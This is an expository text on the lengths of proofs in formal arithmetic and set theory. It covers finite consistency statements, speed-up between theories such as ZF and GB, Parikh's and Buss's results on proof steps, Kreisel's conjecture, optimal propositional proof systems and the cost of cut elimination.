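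These partial definitions can be written in length polynomial in n. Using the one for depth n, T proves that all axioms up to that depth are true and that the rules preserve truth. Now let ψ(x) state that every line is true in every proof with at most x symbols and depth at most n. T proves ψ(0) and that ψ(x) implies ψ(x + 1). It then derives ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on up to ψ(n) one at a time, so it does not need an induction axiom for ψ. Since 0 = 1 is not true, no proof with at most n symbols contains it, which gives Con_T(n). The total length is polynomial in n.

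The method works for any finitely axiomatised theory that is sequential, meaning that it can code a finite sequence of its objects as a single object. Even very weak fragments of arithmetic and set theory have this property. The method also works for PA and ZF, whose infinitely many axioms come from suitable templates.

In 1987 Pudlák narrowed the gap between the two bounds for proof systems that include Rosser's C-rule. After proving ∃xφ(x), this rule lets one introduce a new constant c and assert φ(c), which formalises the phrase "let c be such a number". Later lines can refer to c without repeating φ. For finitely axiomatised sequential theories with this rule, the shortest proof of Con_T(n) has at least a constant times n/(log n)² symbols and at most a constant times n. Ignoring the constants and taking logarithms to base 2, these bounds are about 2,500 and one million when n is one million.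 *The Lengths of Proofs* notes that the C-rule appears to shorten some proofs, but that nobody has proved a speed-up over the ordinary calculus.

The improved upper bound relies on two ways of shortening the proof. First, one can convert a contradiction with n symbols into one whose formulas have depth proportional to √n. Proofs about a truth definition for depth d take about d² symbols, so the total for depth √n is proportional to n. Second, T can prove ψ(n) in about (log n)² symbols, without first proving ψ for every smaller number.

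### Speed-up from adding Con_T

T + Con_T proves Con_T(n) by substituting n into its new axiom, so the proof length is on the order of log n. In T, the shortest proof has length between n^ε and some larger fixed power of n. The speed-up on these sentences is therefore exponential. We can increase it by using numbers that are much larger than the length of their descriptions, such as a googolplex.

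Let f be a provably total function of T, such as one that grows very fast. T may have no symbol for f, so Con_T(f(n)) abbreviates the sentence "there is a number y such that y = f(n) and Con_T(y)". *The Lengths of Proofs* gives a theorem for sufficiently strong theories T and increasing functions f:

There is a number δ > 0 such that every proof of Con_T(f(n)) in T has at least f(n)^δ symbols, while T + Con_T has a proof whose length is on the order of log n.

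The theorem also requires T to have short proofs of correct equations f(n) = m. This is a mild restriction. If a program calculates f(n) in s steps, the function g(n) = 2^s is at least as large as f, and its values are easy to verify by following the program.

For the lower bound, let m be the value of f(n). T can prove f(n) = m in at most a power of log m symbols, so any proof of Con_T(f(n)) in T becomes a proof of Con_T(m) with only that small addition. Since Con_T(m) needs more than m^ε symbols, Con_T(f(n)) needs nearly as many. A proof in T + Con_T does not require calculating m. T proves that f has a value for every input, and the added axiom states that Con_T(y) holds for every y, so it holds for f(n). This proof is the same for every n except for the numeral for n.

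As a concrete case, the table shows the lower bound (2_n)^δ for two possible values of δ, where 2_n is the value of an exponential tower of n twos.

| n | 2_n | Lower bound if δ = 1/10 | Lower bound if δ = 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 1.3 | 1.003 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 3 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 2^65,536 | a number with 1,973 digits | about 5 × 10^19 |
| 6 | 2^(2^65,536) | 2 to a power that has 19,728 digits | 2 to a power that has 19,726 digits |

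The theorem gives no value for δ, which depends on T and on how proofs are coded. Up to n = 4, the bound is uninformative because the sentence itself has more symbols than the bound. At n = 5, the bound depends heavily on δ, and with δ = 1/10,000 it would be only 94 symbols. From n = 6 on, any proof would be too long for anyone to write down, for any plausible value of δ.

In T + Con_T, the length is at most C·log n for large n, and the constant C is also unspecified. When n is as small as 5 or 6, almost all of the proof is a fixed part that proves every stack of twos has a value and applies the axiom Con_T. Going from n = 5 to n = 6 changes only the numeral, which has three binary digits in both cases.

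The speed-up here covers only the provably total functions of T, whereas the theorem of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski covers every computable function and works for any unprovable axiom. However, this result gives explicit sentences of a known form and shows how their complexity relates to the size of the speed-up. Primitive recursive functions are those that a program can calculate with loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. Sentences that attribute a primitive recursive property to a particular number are enough to give a speed-up that exceeds any given primitive recursive function.

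### Speed-up without new theorems

Finite consistency statements also show how a conservative extension can shorten proofs. GB proves the same sentences about sets as ZF, so it cannot prove Con_ZF. But in unpublished work, Solovay found a formula I(x) for which GB proves I(0), that I(x) implies I(x + 1), and that I(x) implies Con_ZF(x). Induction for I would show that I holds of every number, and so prove Con_ZF. But I(x) quantifies over classes, and GB has no induction for such formulas.

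A cut is a formula that holds of 0, holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, and holds of everything below any number it holds of. GB cannot prove that the cut I contains every number, but it can prove that I contains any particular number, and it can do so in few steps even for very large numbers. Let J(x) hold when y + 2^x is in I for every y in I. J holds of 0, because 2^0 = 1 and I contains y + 1 whenever it contains y. If J holds of x, then adding 2^x twice to any member of I gives another member of I. This is the same as adding 2^(x+1), so J holds of x + 1. Thus J is also a cut, and taking y = 0 shows that 2^x is in I whenever x is in J.

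One can then apply the same construction to J, and so on for n + 1 rounds. The last cut contains 0, so the one before it contains 2^0 = 1, the one before that contains 2, and the next ones contain 4, 16 and 65,536. After n + 1 steps back, GB has proved that I contains 2_n, and hence Con_ZF(2_n). Each definition uses the previous cut twice, which would double the formula's length every round, but an equivalent formula uses it only once.

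With this method, GB proves Con_ZF(2_n) in a number of symbols proportional to n². A ZF proof of the same sentence needs at least (2_n)^ε symbols for some ε > 0. Together, these bounds give the tower-of-twos speed-up described earlier. Solovay's upper bound has the same form.

ZF has no such shortcut, because no consistent theory T that contains Q and has quickly recognisable axioms can prove its own consistency on a cut. For any cut, T can prove in about (log n)² symbols that n belongs to it. If T also proved Con_T(x) for every x in the cut, it would have proofs of Con_T(n) shorter than the lower bound of n^ε. The second incompleteness theorem therefore holds even for consistency restricted to a cut.

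ACA_0 extends PA much as GB extends ZF, and *Lévy-Montague reflection is Π^1_1-conservative over WKL_0* describes the speed-up of ACA_0 over PA as hyperexponential too.

Primitive recursive arithmetic, or PRA, has a symbol for every primitive recursive function and allows induction only for formulas without quantifiers. Many logicians take it as the formal version of Hilbert's finitary reasoning. If IΣ_1 proves that for every x there is a y with some mechanically checkable property, PRA proves it too. But Zach reports a result by Caldon and Ignjatović that IΣ_1 has super-exponential speed-up over PRA. He also notes that two weak fragments of second-order arithmetic, RCA_0 and WKL_0, have no significant speed-up over IΣ_1.

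WKL_0 includes the principle that every infinite binary tree has an infinite path. It proves much of classical analysis, and PRA proves all of its theorems of the form just described. This is a partial success for Hilbert's programme, since PRA can in principle prove these theorems without infinite sets, but the finitary proof may be far too long to write down. Nearly all of the increase in length comes from replacing the induction of IΣ_1 with that of PRA, and very little from removing the infinite sets.

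The size of the speed-up can depend heavily on the base theory. *The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size over a weak base theory* (2026) examines a consequence of Ramsey's theorem for pairs: for every colouring of pairs of numbers with two colours, there is an infinite set in which each member forms pairs of a single colour with all sufficiently large members. Adding this principle to RCA_0^*, a version of RCA_0 with less induction, gives a speed-up that exceeds every fixed number of nested exponentials. The sentences are again finite consistency statements, here for a weak arithmetic with exponentiation and up to lengths given by exponential towers of twos. Over the stronger base theory that Le Houérou and Patey use, adding the full Ramsey theorem for pairs shortens proofs only polynomially.

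### Finite consistency of stronger theories

PA and many other theories have polynomial-length proofs of their own finite consistency. Pudlák conjectured that they have none for much stronger theories, and in particular that T has no polynomial-length proofs of Con_{T+Con_T}(n). One reason to expect this is that short proofs of finite consistency can be chained, so if R has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of S, and S has them for T, then R has them for T. Pudlák points out that if every theory T had such proofs for T + Con_T, then every theory would also have them for the stronger theories obtained by adding further consistency axioms any fixed number of times.

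A theory can sometimes have short proofs of the finite consistency of a stronger theory, even when it does not prove the added axiom. Pavel Hrubeš showed that for any finitely axiomatised sequential theory S, there is a true sentence φ that S does not prove but for which S has polynomial-length proofs of Con_{S+φ}(n). One can even choose φ to be unprovable in a given stronger theory. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* gives a less artificial example. "Slow consistency" is a weakened form of Con_PA that PA still does not prove, and PA has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency of PA with this axiom added.

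Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, gives a sufficient condition for short proofs. Suppose that S has polynomial-length proofs of its own finite consistency, and the weak base theory S^1_2 proves that if S is consistent, then so is S + φ. Then S also has polynomial-length proofs of Con_{S+φ}(n). In an earlier version, Monroe conjectured that a similar condition, with a somewhat stronger base theory, was both necessary and sufficient. Hrubeš's construction shows that it is not necessary.

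Joosten (2006), in *Propositional proof systems and fast consistency provers*, calls a theory a fast consistency prover if it has short proofs of finite consistency for every other consistent theory. He proves that none exists if the other theories may have any set of axioms that a program can list. A simple construction shows why. Given a consistent theory S with enough arithmetic, let a program list the axioms of Q while it searches for a contradiction in S. If it finds one, it adds 0 = 1 to the list. Since S is consistent, the program lists only the axioms of Q, so the theory T that it defines is consistent. But for all except the smallest n, the sentence Con_T(n), formulated using this program, implies Con_S, because a contradiction in S would make 0 = 1 an axiom of T. S does not prove Con_S, so for these n it does not prove Con_T(n) at all.

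The construction fails if the axioms of T must be recognisable in polynomial time. An axiom that depends on a contradiction in S would then have to be long enough for that contradiction to be checked, for example by including it as padding. Con_T(n) would rule out contradictions in S only up to about n symbols, and S may be able to prove in polynomial length that none exist up to that size. It is still an open problem whether a fast consistency prover exists for theories with quickly recognisable axioms.

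Krajíček and Pudlák showed that a fast consistency prover exists exactly when propositional logic has an optimal proof system. A propositional proof system is any method of certifying tautologies (formulas that are true however one assigns truth values to their variables) whose certificates a program can check in polynomial time. It is optimal if its shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system.

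If NP = coNP, then some propositional proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies, and that system is optimal. Proving that no fast consistency prover exists would therefore prove NP ≠ coNP, and hence P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) still called P ≠ NP a conjecture in late November, the day after Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of its algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. According to *Recursive Jump Operators and Optimal Proof Systems* (2026), the known proofs that a set has no optimal proof system, due to Jochen Messner, apply to sets in complexity classes above coNP, which contains the set of tautologies.

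Joosten doubts that a fast consistency prover exists. The axioms of T might include the consistency of set theory with a very large infinite cardinal, and it is hard to see how a fixed weaker theory could do much better than check every possible proof. Monroe gives an equivalent form of the conjecture in which a single family of axioms replaces all the theories T. The Busy Beaver number BB(k) is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with k states can run. Suppose a machine with k states searches for contradictions in T and halts only if it finds one. If it is still running after BB(k) steps, it will never halt, so T is consistent. An axiom giving the value of BB(k) therefore makes Con_T provable, once k is large enough for such a machine. Monroe proves that there is no optimal propositional proof system if and only if every sound theory with quickly recognisable axioms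 lacks, for all sufficiently large k, polynomial-length proofs of finite consistency for S^1_2 with exponentiation and the value of BB(k).

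## Counting steps instead of symbols: Buss's proof of Gödel's claim

Gödel counted steps, but the proofs described so far count symbols. They do not carry over, because a single line can be arbitrarily long.

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's argument fails when length is measured in steps, because its program has to check every text up to a calculated length, and there are infinitely many texts with up to a given number of steps.

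Friedman and Pudlák's argument about finite consistency statements fails for a different reason. It relies on T being able to verify a proof of n symbols in about n^k symbols. But a proof of n steps may contain lines of any length, and the number of steps T needs to verify it can depend on that length as well as on n.

### Deciding whether a proof with k steps exists

The k-provability problem is to decide whether a formula has a proof with at most k steps. Suppose that a program solves this problem for T, and that T contains Robinson arithmetic and does not prove α. In Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's argument, the program could then replace the search through all texts. T + α proves every sentence α ∨ ψ in three steps, but no fixed number of steps would be enough for T to prove every such sentence that is a theorem of T. The speed-up in steps would therefore be unbounded.

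Whether such a program exists depends on the proof system. In 1991 Buss showed that none exists for one version of the sequent calculus, Gerhard Gentzen's format in which each line pairs a list of assumptions with a list of possible conclusions. For any set of numbers that a program can list, Buss found a formula φ(x) and a number k such that φ(n) has a proof of at most k lines exactly when n is in the set. Some of these sets are undecidable, so k-provability is undecidable even for a fixed k.

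That result does not cover every system. In the survey of Parikh's work, Buss describes the problem as open for schematic formulations of first-order logic or PA in general when the language has a function symbol with two arguments, such as +. *On Notions of Provability* (Santos, 2023) shows that the problem is decidable for particular values of k in the usual axiomatisation of PA.

### Parikh's method

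In 1973 Parikh proved the step-length claim for second-order arithmetic over PA by choosing a language in which k-provability is decidable. His version of PA, called PA\*, has 0 and S but replaces the function symbols for addition and multiplication with the relation symbols A(x, y, z), meaning x + y = z, and M(x, y, z), meaning x · y = z.

Parikh separated the plan of a proof from the formulas in it. A proof analysis specifies, for each line, which axiom scheme or rule yields it and which earlier lines the rule uses, but leaves the formulas open. Here is an analysis with three lines:

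1. the axiom ∀xA(x, 0, x);
2. an instance of the scheme ∀xP(x) → P(t);
3. modus ponens, from lines 1 and 2.

Modus ponens applies only if the left half of line 2 is the same formula as line 1, so P(x) must be A(x, 0, x). Since t is unrestricted, the analysis yields a proof of A(t, 0, t) for every term t, and of nothing else. Unification is the process of finding formulas and terms that make such pairs of expressions identical.

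A schematic system has only finitely many analyses with k lines. If it has 20 schemes and rules, each using no more than two earlier lines, there are at most 20k² choices for each line and (20k²)^k for the whole analysis. For k = 3, that is under six million. A program can go through them all, provided it can tell which ones yield a proof of the given formula.

The logical structure of the formulas causes no difficulty. Krajíček proved that every schematic system has a constant c such that any formula B with a k-step proof also has a k-step proof in which no formula is deeper than ck plus the depth of B. A scheme such as P → (Q → P) fixes only the top few levels of a formula, so one can replace anything further down with a trivial formula such as y = y, as long as identical pieces get the same replacement and the theorem stays intact.

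Then only the terms can grow without limit. In PA\*, every term is a string of S's followed by 0 or a variable, so the number of S's and the last symbol determine it. Substituting S(S(S(0))) for x in S(S(x)) gives a term with 2 + 3 = 5 S's. Every condition that an analysis puts on its terms becomes an equation of this kind between unknown numbers. Presburger arithmetic is decidable and can express that such equations have a solution, so a program can solve the k-provability problem for PA\*.

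The same method shows that, for any formula A(x) and any k, the numbers n for which PA\* proves A(n) in at most k steps form a finite set together with finitely many arithmetic progressions. For example, let A(x) state that x is prime. An infinite arithmetic progression with common difference d that contains a number m ≥ 2 also contains m + md = m(1 + d), which is composite. Since PA\* does not prove that any composite number is prime, for any k it can prove primality in at most k steps for only finitely many primes.

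Parikh then proved a more general theorem: if there is a fixed k such that PA\* proves A(n) in at most k steps for every n, then PA\* proves ∀xA(x). Buss outlines the proof:

1. For each analysis with at most k lines, the equations give a formula of Presburger arithmetic that is true of n exactly when the analysis yields a proof of A(n). Joining these formulas with "or" gives a formula B(x) stating that A(x) has a proof with at most k steps.
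2. By assumption, B(n) is true for every n. Presburger arithmetic proves every true sentence of its language, so it proves ∀xB(x), and so does PA\*.
3. The proofs in question need only formulas of limited logical complexity. PA\* can define truth for such formulas and prove that these proofs have true conclusions.
4. PA\* therefore proves that A(x) is true for every x.

To show the speed-up, let A(n) be the statement that PA\* has no proof of a contradiction with at most n steps. Second-order arithmetic proves that PA\* is consistent, and from this it derives each A(n) in a few more steps, whatever n is. If PA\* could also prove every A(n) within a fixed number of steps, it would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. The same argument works for the sentences Con_{PA\*}(n), which limit the number of symbols rather than steps.

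Krajíček's 1989 proof for all orders also used relations for addition and multiplication. Function symbols would break the method because they make terms branch. Substituting t for x in x + x gives t + t, and in general a term with n copies of x becomes one with n copies of t. The number of symbols in the result therefore depends on n times the length of t, where both numbers are unknown. No program can decide in general whether equations that combine addition and multiplication have solutions in the natural numbers.

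In 1981 Warren Goldfarb proved that this kind of unification is undecidable when the language allows arbitrary function symbols. William Farmer later showed that it is decidable when every function symbol has one argument, as S does. Vladimir Orevkov showed, as did Krajíček and Pudlák, that no program can always determine whether an analysis corresponds to an actual proof. This alone does not make k-provability undecidable, since a formula that has no proof with one analysis may have an equally short proof with another.

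### Kreisel's conjecture

Parikh's theorem about PA\* is a special case of a conjecture by Georg Kreisel, which Friedman included in a 1975 list of 102 open problems in logic. In *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*, Cavagnetto states the conjecture for PA: if there is a k such that, for every n, PA proves A(n) in k steps, with n written as n copies of S followed by 0, then PA proves ∀xA(x).

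Intuitively, a short proof about a large number cannot use everything about that number. If n is 10^100, a 50-step proof of A(n) cannot deal with the S's in the numeral one at a time. It has to treat long runs of them as blocks, and the same proof should work for blocks of other lengths. This intuition is nearly exact in PA\*, where, beyond a certain size, whether A(n) has a k-step proof depends only on the remainder when n is divided by some fixed number.

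When + and · are function symbols, a proof can use more of a number's structure without using more steps. Suppose we add to PA, as an axiom, every true equation that gives the sum or product of two numerals, such as 2 + 3 = 5. PA already proves each of these equations, so the enlarged theory proves nothing new, but calculations take far fewer steps. Evaluating a fixed polynomial now takes the same number of steps whatever numbers we put into it.

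This is enough to make the conjecture false for the enlarged theory. Let A(n) state that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. A program can check A(n) for each n, so by a theorem about polynomial equations that Buss's proof also uses, PA can prove that A(n) holds exactly when a fixed equation with n as a parameter has a solution. For any particular n, one can write down a solution and verify it in a number of steps that does not depend on n. Every A(n) therefore has a proof within the same fixed number of steps, but ∀xA(x) states that PA is consistent, which the enlarged theory cannot prove.

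The enlarged theory is not schematic, because its new axioms do not come from finitely many templates. But the conjecture also fails for some theories that differ from PA only slightly. In 2007 Hrubeš showed that it fails when PA is extended with a function symbol for subtraction and an axiom that defines it. Matthias Baaz and Pudlák proved the conjecture for LΣ_1, a fragment of PA with restricted induction. For PA itself, Santos still described it as open in 2023.

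If the conjecture held for PA in its usual language, Parikh's proof of speed-up would carry over directly to that language. Buss found proofs of speed-up that do not depend on the conjecture.

### The theorem of 1994

Burel (2008), in *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo*, gives the statement in three parts, and Buss adds that the sentences can be Π1. For every i ≥ 0, there is an infinite family of Π1 sentences such that:

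1. Z_i proves every sentence in the family.
2. There is a fixed number k such that Z_{i+1} proves every sentence in the family in at most k steps.
3. There is no fixed number k such that Z_i proves every sentence in the family in at most k steps.

This is stronger than Gödel's claim about computable functions. Let f be any function from numbers to numbers, computable or not, and let M be the largest of f(0), f(1), …, f(k). If φ is in the family and its shortest proof in Z_{i+1} has l steps, then l is at most k, so f(l) is at most M. By the third part, some sentences in the family have shortest proofs in Z_i with more than M steps, and therefore more than f(l) steps. There are infinitely many such sentences, because otherwise some fixed number of steps would be enough to prove every sentence in the family in Z_i, which contradicts the third part.

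A single family therefore gives speed-up by every function. This is impossible when proof length is measured in symbols, because some function always bounds the increase. Even if we consider only computable functions, no explicit sequence of theorems can give speed-up by all of them, by Royer's criterion.

The theorem holds for schematic systems and for what Buss calls weakly schematic systems. According to the abstract of Buss's paper, a weakly schematic system may take as axioms all tautologies and all generalisations of axioms, which are axioms preceded by any number of universal quantifiers. A system with only finitely many templates and without these additions would need more and more steps to derive deeper and deeper tautologies.

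For example, put 2n negation signs in front of 0 = 0. The resulting formula is true for every n, but in an ordinary schematic system its shortest proof grows in proportion to n. By Krajíček's method, we could turn a much shorter proof into a proof of something false by replacing the inner part of the formula with its negation. In a weakly schematic system, the proof has three steps: 0 = 0, the tautology that 0 = 0 implies the formula with 2n negations, and modus ponens. By allowing such shortcuts in Z_i, Buss showed that the speed-up does not come merely from the number of steps propositional logic takes. A lower bound on steps that holds with the extra axioms also holds without them, since removing axioms never makes a proof shorter.

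### Sentences about their own proofs

According to Buss, the first proof uses sentences stating that they have only long proofs in Z_i, and a theorem about Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the theorem's proof in 1970, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. According to the theorem, for every set of numbers that a program can list, there is a polynomial equation with a parameter j that has a solution in the natural numbers exactly when j is in the set. For the set of composite numbers, one such equation is j = (x + 2)(y + 2).

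The ingredients fit together as follows. Let M be a program that, given a number j, searches for a proof of a certain sentence φ_j in Z_i with at most j steps, and halts if it finds one. The numbers on which M halts form a set that a program can list, so some equation P(j, x_1, …, x_m) = Q(j, x_1, …, x_m) has a solution exactly when M halts on j. Let φ_j be the sentence

∀x_1 … ∀x_m P(j, x_1, …, x_m) ≠ Q(j, x_1, …, x_m).

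The sentence φ_j states that the equation has no solution, and hence that M never finds a proof of φ_j with at most j steps. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that one can write a program that uses its own text as data. M can therefore work out what φ_j is, even though the definition of φ_j mentions M, which avoids the apparent circularity. The recursion theorem makes self-reference possible here, as the diagonal lemma does for Gödel's sentence.

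Each φ_j is Π1, because a program can check the inequality for any particular values of the variables. The sentences differ only in the numeral for j.

**Z_i has no proof of φ_j with j steps or fewer.** If it had one, M would find it and halt, and the equation would have a solution. Z_i could then prove by calculation that the solution is correct, and so prove ¬φ_j as well. This is impossible because Z_i is consistent.

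**Z_i proves φ_j.** In Z_i, we can reason about all proofs with at most j steps at once, though we cannot check every text, as we could in PA for the sentence G about a googolplex. Suppose that φ_j had a proof with at most j steps. By Krajíček's bound, which PA can prove, it would also have one in which every formula has at most a certain depth, which depends only on j and the form of φ_j. Z_i can define truth for formulas up to that depth and prove that every such proof has a true conclusion. So φ_j would be true, which would mean that it has no proof with at most j steps, a contradiction. Z_i therefore proves that φ_j has no such proof, which is equivalent to φ_j. For weakly schematic systems, the argument needs a similar bound on the complexity of the quantifiers, since tautologies can be arbitrarily deep.

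**Z_{i+1} proves every φ_j within a fixed number of steps.** The argument that Z_i has no short proof of φ_j uses only the consistency of Z_i and facts about calculation. Z_{i+1} proves that Z_i is consistent, so it can carry out this argument and prove the single sentence "for every j, φ_j". Each φ_j then follows in two more steps, an instance of the logical axiom ∀xP(x) → P(t) and modus ponens. The length of the numeral for j does not affect the number of steps.

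The constant k is thus the number of steps in one general proof, plus two. If the general proof takes a million steps, Z_{i+1} proves φ_j in at most 1,000,002 steps for every j. When j is a googol, every proof of φ_j in Z_i has more than a googol steps, and the number of steps required grows without limit as j increases.

This argument does not require a program to solve equations between terms, so it works even though + and · are function symbols. Parikh had to show that a fixed bound on the steps would let PA\* prove a general statement that it cannot prove, whereas here the lower bound for each φ_j follows directly from what φ_j states.

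### A proof without self-reference

Buss also gave a second proof, based loosely on a method of Richard Statman's, that avoids self-referential sentences. It belongs with a general theorem, due to Statman and Buss, for theories axiomatised by finitely many schemes:

If T is such a theory and does not prove the sentence α, then infinitely many theorems of T have proofs in T + α within a fixed number of steps, but no fixed number of steps is enough to prove every one of them in T.

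The theorem needs no assumption about arithmetic or undecidability. One way to prove it uses the disjunctions of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski again, with a much simpler right half. Let ψ_n be the sentence

∃x_1 ∃x_2 … ∃x_n (0 = 0).

(If the language has no 0, any provable sentence without quantifiers, or with a fixed number of them, can replace 0 = 0.) The quantifiers have no effect, so ψ_n is trivially true. T + α proves α ∨ ψ_n in three steps for every n. T also proves it by starting from 0 = 0 and adding one quantifier at a time.

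Suppose T had a proof of α ∨ ψ_n with k steps, where n is much larger than k. A formula's level is the greatest number of quantifiers nested inside one another in it. Each use of an axiom scheme or rule depends on how quantifiers behave at only a few levels, say at most c. Tautologies don't depend on any, because each quantified formula in them counts as a unit. A generalised axiom may start with a long string of universal quantifiers, but we can ignore these too, for a reason explained below.

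The k steps together depend on at most ck levels. If n is large enough, there is a level r, higher than any in α or in the single axioms of T, on which no step depends. We then replace every formula of level r in the proof that begins with ∃ by 0 = 1, and every one that begins with ∀ by 0 = 0. Each application of a scheme or rule remains correct, because the replacement is the same everywhere. If a replacement falls within the string of quantifiers in front of a generalised axiom, the line becomes 0 = 0 with fewer quantifiers in front, which is still provable.

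The last line of the altered proof is α ∨ ∃x_1 … ∃x_{n−r} (0 = 1). T refutes the right half, so T proves α. This contradicts the assumption that T does not prove α, so no such proof exists. The number of steps in T must therefore grow at least in proportion to n.

Taking α to be Con_{Z_i} gives unbounded speed-up of Z_{i+1} over Z_i, since Z_{i+1} proves this sentence in some fixed number of steps. The argument also works when the added axiom is false.

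These examples also show that an unbounded speed-up in steps can mean little. When n is 1,000, T needs roughly 2,000 steps to prove α ∨ ψ_n by adding quantifiers, while T + α needs three. The proof in T has about three million symbols and the proof in T + α has about 4,000, each plus a few copies of α. As n grows, the number of symbols increases only in proportion to n² in T and to n in T + α. The speed-up in steps is unbounded because the theorems get longer while their proofs in T + α keep the same number of steps.

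The sentences φ_j of the first proof are better evidence of a real saving. They all have the same logical form, and the numeral for j has about log j digits in binary. Z_{i+1} can therefore prove φ_j with on the order of log j symbols, whereas a proof in Z_i has more than j steps and so more than j symbols. For these sentences, the speed-up is at least exponential when counting symbols as well.

### Finite consistency statements measured in steps

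Finite consistency statements gave the clearest explicit speed-up in symbols, and Parikh used them for PA\*. But Buss reports that, for arithmetic in its usual language, they do not seem to work as examples for the step-length theorem, so the first proof uses the sentences φ_j instead.

Let Con^step_T(n) state that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n steps. This sentence rules out infinitely many texts, whereas Con_T(n) rules out only finitely many. Pudlák's polynomial upper bound still holds, so T has a proof of Con^step_T(n) whose number of symbols is at most a fixed power of n. The argument uses unification to limit the complexity of the formulas needed in an n-step proof, and then defines truth for formulas of that complexity.

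A proof with at most n symbols has at most n steps, so Con^step_T(n) implies Con_T(n). Proofs of Con^step_T(n) in T therefore also need at least about n^ε symbols. But those symbols might be in a few very long lines, so this gives no lower bound on the number of steps.

In 2021 Buss posed the open problem of finding such a lower bound for theories like PA, PRA and S^1_2. He asked whether every proof of Con^step_T(n) in T must have more than n^ε steps for some ε > 0. For PA, Kreisel's conjecture would at least imply that no fixed number of steps is enough for all n, since PA would otherwise prove its own consistency. It would not imply how fast the number of steps must grow. Buss also points out that the proposed bound can fail if all true equations for sums and products of numerals are axioms, so the answer can depend on the formalisation.

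## How far the result depends on the way a system is written down

The length of a proof depends on notation as well as on the theorem. Buss quotes Gottlob Frege's warning from 1893 that an author can make a proof look short by leaving out steps. Speed-up might then be an artefact of badly chosen axioms and rules in the weaker theory. If every true sentence were an axiom, every proof would have one line, and no stronger theory could shorten it.

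No program can recognise the axioms of that system, so it isn't a formal theory. But similar tricks are still possible if we require only that a program can check proofs, however slowly. Let a new-style proof of φ consist of φ followed by n strokes, and let the checker accept it if φ has an ordinary proof with at most 2_n symbols, where 2_n is again a tower of n twos. The checker can decide this by searching all texts up to that length, so the new-style proof doesn't need to contain the ordinary one. A theorem whose shortest ordinary proof has 2^65,536 symbols now has a proof that consists of the theorem and five strokes.

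### Quick checking

Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow ruled out such systems in 1979. In their definition, as Burel gives it, a proof system for a theory T is a function that maps texts to theorems of T, reaches every theorem, and can be computed in polynomial time. Ordinary proofs fit this definition if the function maps each correct proof to its last line and every other text to some fixed theorem, such as 0 = 0. The system with strokes doesn't fit, because its checker takes far too long. Burel concedes that polynomial time is an arbitrary threshold, but it is the usual formal approximation of feasible checking.

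Propositional logic shows why the time limit matters. A program can recognise any tautology by checking its truth table, so a system with all tautologies as axioms is decidable. But the table for a formula with 100 variables has 2^100 rows, and a polynomial-time test for tautologies would imply that P = NP.

Requiring that axioms can be checked quickly preserves the speed-up result for the number of symbols in a proof, but not for the number of steps. In the survey of Parikh's work, Buss describes a counterexample based on a method of William Craig's. The new axioms are all sentences of the form A ∧ (k = k), where k is the numeral for the code of an ordinary proof of A. A program can read off k, decode the proof and check it in time polynomial in the length of the axiom. Every theorem A then has a three-step proof: the new axiom, the logical axiom (A ∧ B) → A with k = k for B, and modus ponens.

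If we axiomatise both Z_i and Z_{i+1} in this way, no theorem of either needs more than three steps, and Gödel's claim about steps is false. But the proofs are no shorter in symbols. Even in binary, the numeral k is about as long as the proof it encodes, so each axiom contains a complete encoded proof. Parikh required schematic systems because their finitely many templates exclude such axioms.

### Systems that simulate one another

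One proof system polynomially simulates another if it can prove each of the other's theorems with at most a polynomial increase in symbols, and two systems that simulate each other are polynomially equivalent. According to Pakhomov and Daoud, Hilbert-style systems, the sequent calculus with its cut rule, and natural deduction, which lets a proof make temporary assumptions and discharge them later, are all polynomially equivalent. According to Pudlak, any proof system for a logic with implication is polynomially equivalent to one whose only rule is modus ponens and whose axioms a program can recognise in polynomial time.

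A proof can be written as a list, in which later lines may use an earlier line any number of times, or as a tree, in which a line must be proved again for each use. If a list has 100 lines and each line after the first uses the one before it twice, copying it out as a tree would produce 2^99 copies of the first line. A Hilbert-style proof can avoid this by proving, at each stage, the conjunction of all the lines so far. Each stage then uses the previous stage only once and no earlier ones, so the tree's length is at most polynomial in the length of the list.

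Burel shows that translating a Hilbert-style proof in Z_i into natural deduction multiplies the number of steps by at most a constant, and that translating back increases it at most exponentially. If a family of theorems has proofs with a bounded number of steps in one format, it therefore does in the other too, so Buss's theorem does not depend on which of the two we use.

### Removing the cut rule

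Other changes matter much more. In its simplest form, the cut rule of the sequent calculus lets a proof pass from "A yields φ" and "φ yields B" to "A yields B". Here φ is a lemma, which the proof establishes once and then uses without mentioning it in the conclusion. Modus ponens is a special case. (The cuts in Solovay's argument about GB, which are formulas that hold of an initial stretch of the numbers, are unrelated.)

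Gentzen proved in the 1930s that the sequent calculus can prove the same theorems without the cut rule. Apart from changes of terms, a cut-free proof contains only formulas that are parts of the theorem, which makes it easier to analyse. But it may be far longer. No fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the increase, so the growth is called non-elementary.

Pudlak proves this with a small theory that has addition, the function 2^x and a property I. Its axioms for I are that I holds of 0 and that if I holds of x, it holds of x + 1. Let e_0 = 0 and e_{n+1} = 2^{e_n}, so the sequence begins 0, 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536. The sentence to prove is that these axioms imply I(e_n).

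With lemmas, the construction Solovay used for GB gives a proof of length polynomial in n. A cut-free proof has at least e_n lines, because it has to apply the second axiom to each number below e_n separately. If it omitted some number m, we could interpret I as "at most m". Every instance of the axioms in the proof would still be true, but I(e_n) would be false. A cut-free proof therefore has at least 65,536 lines for n = 5 and at least 2^65,536 for n = 6.

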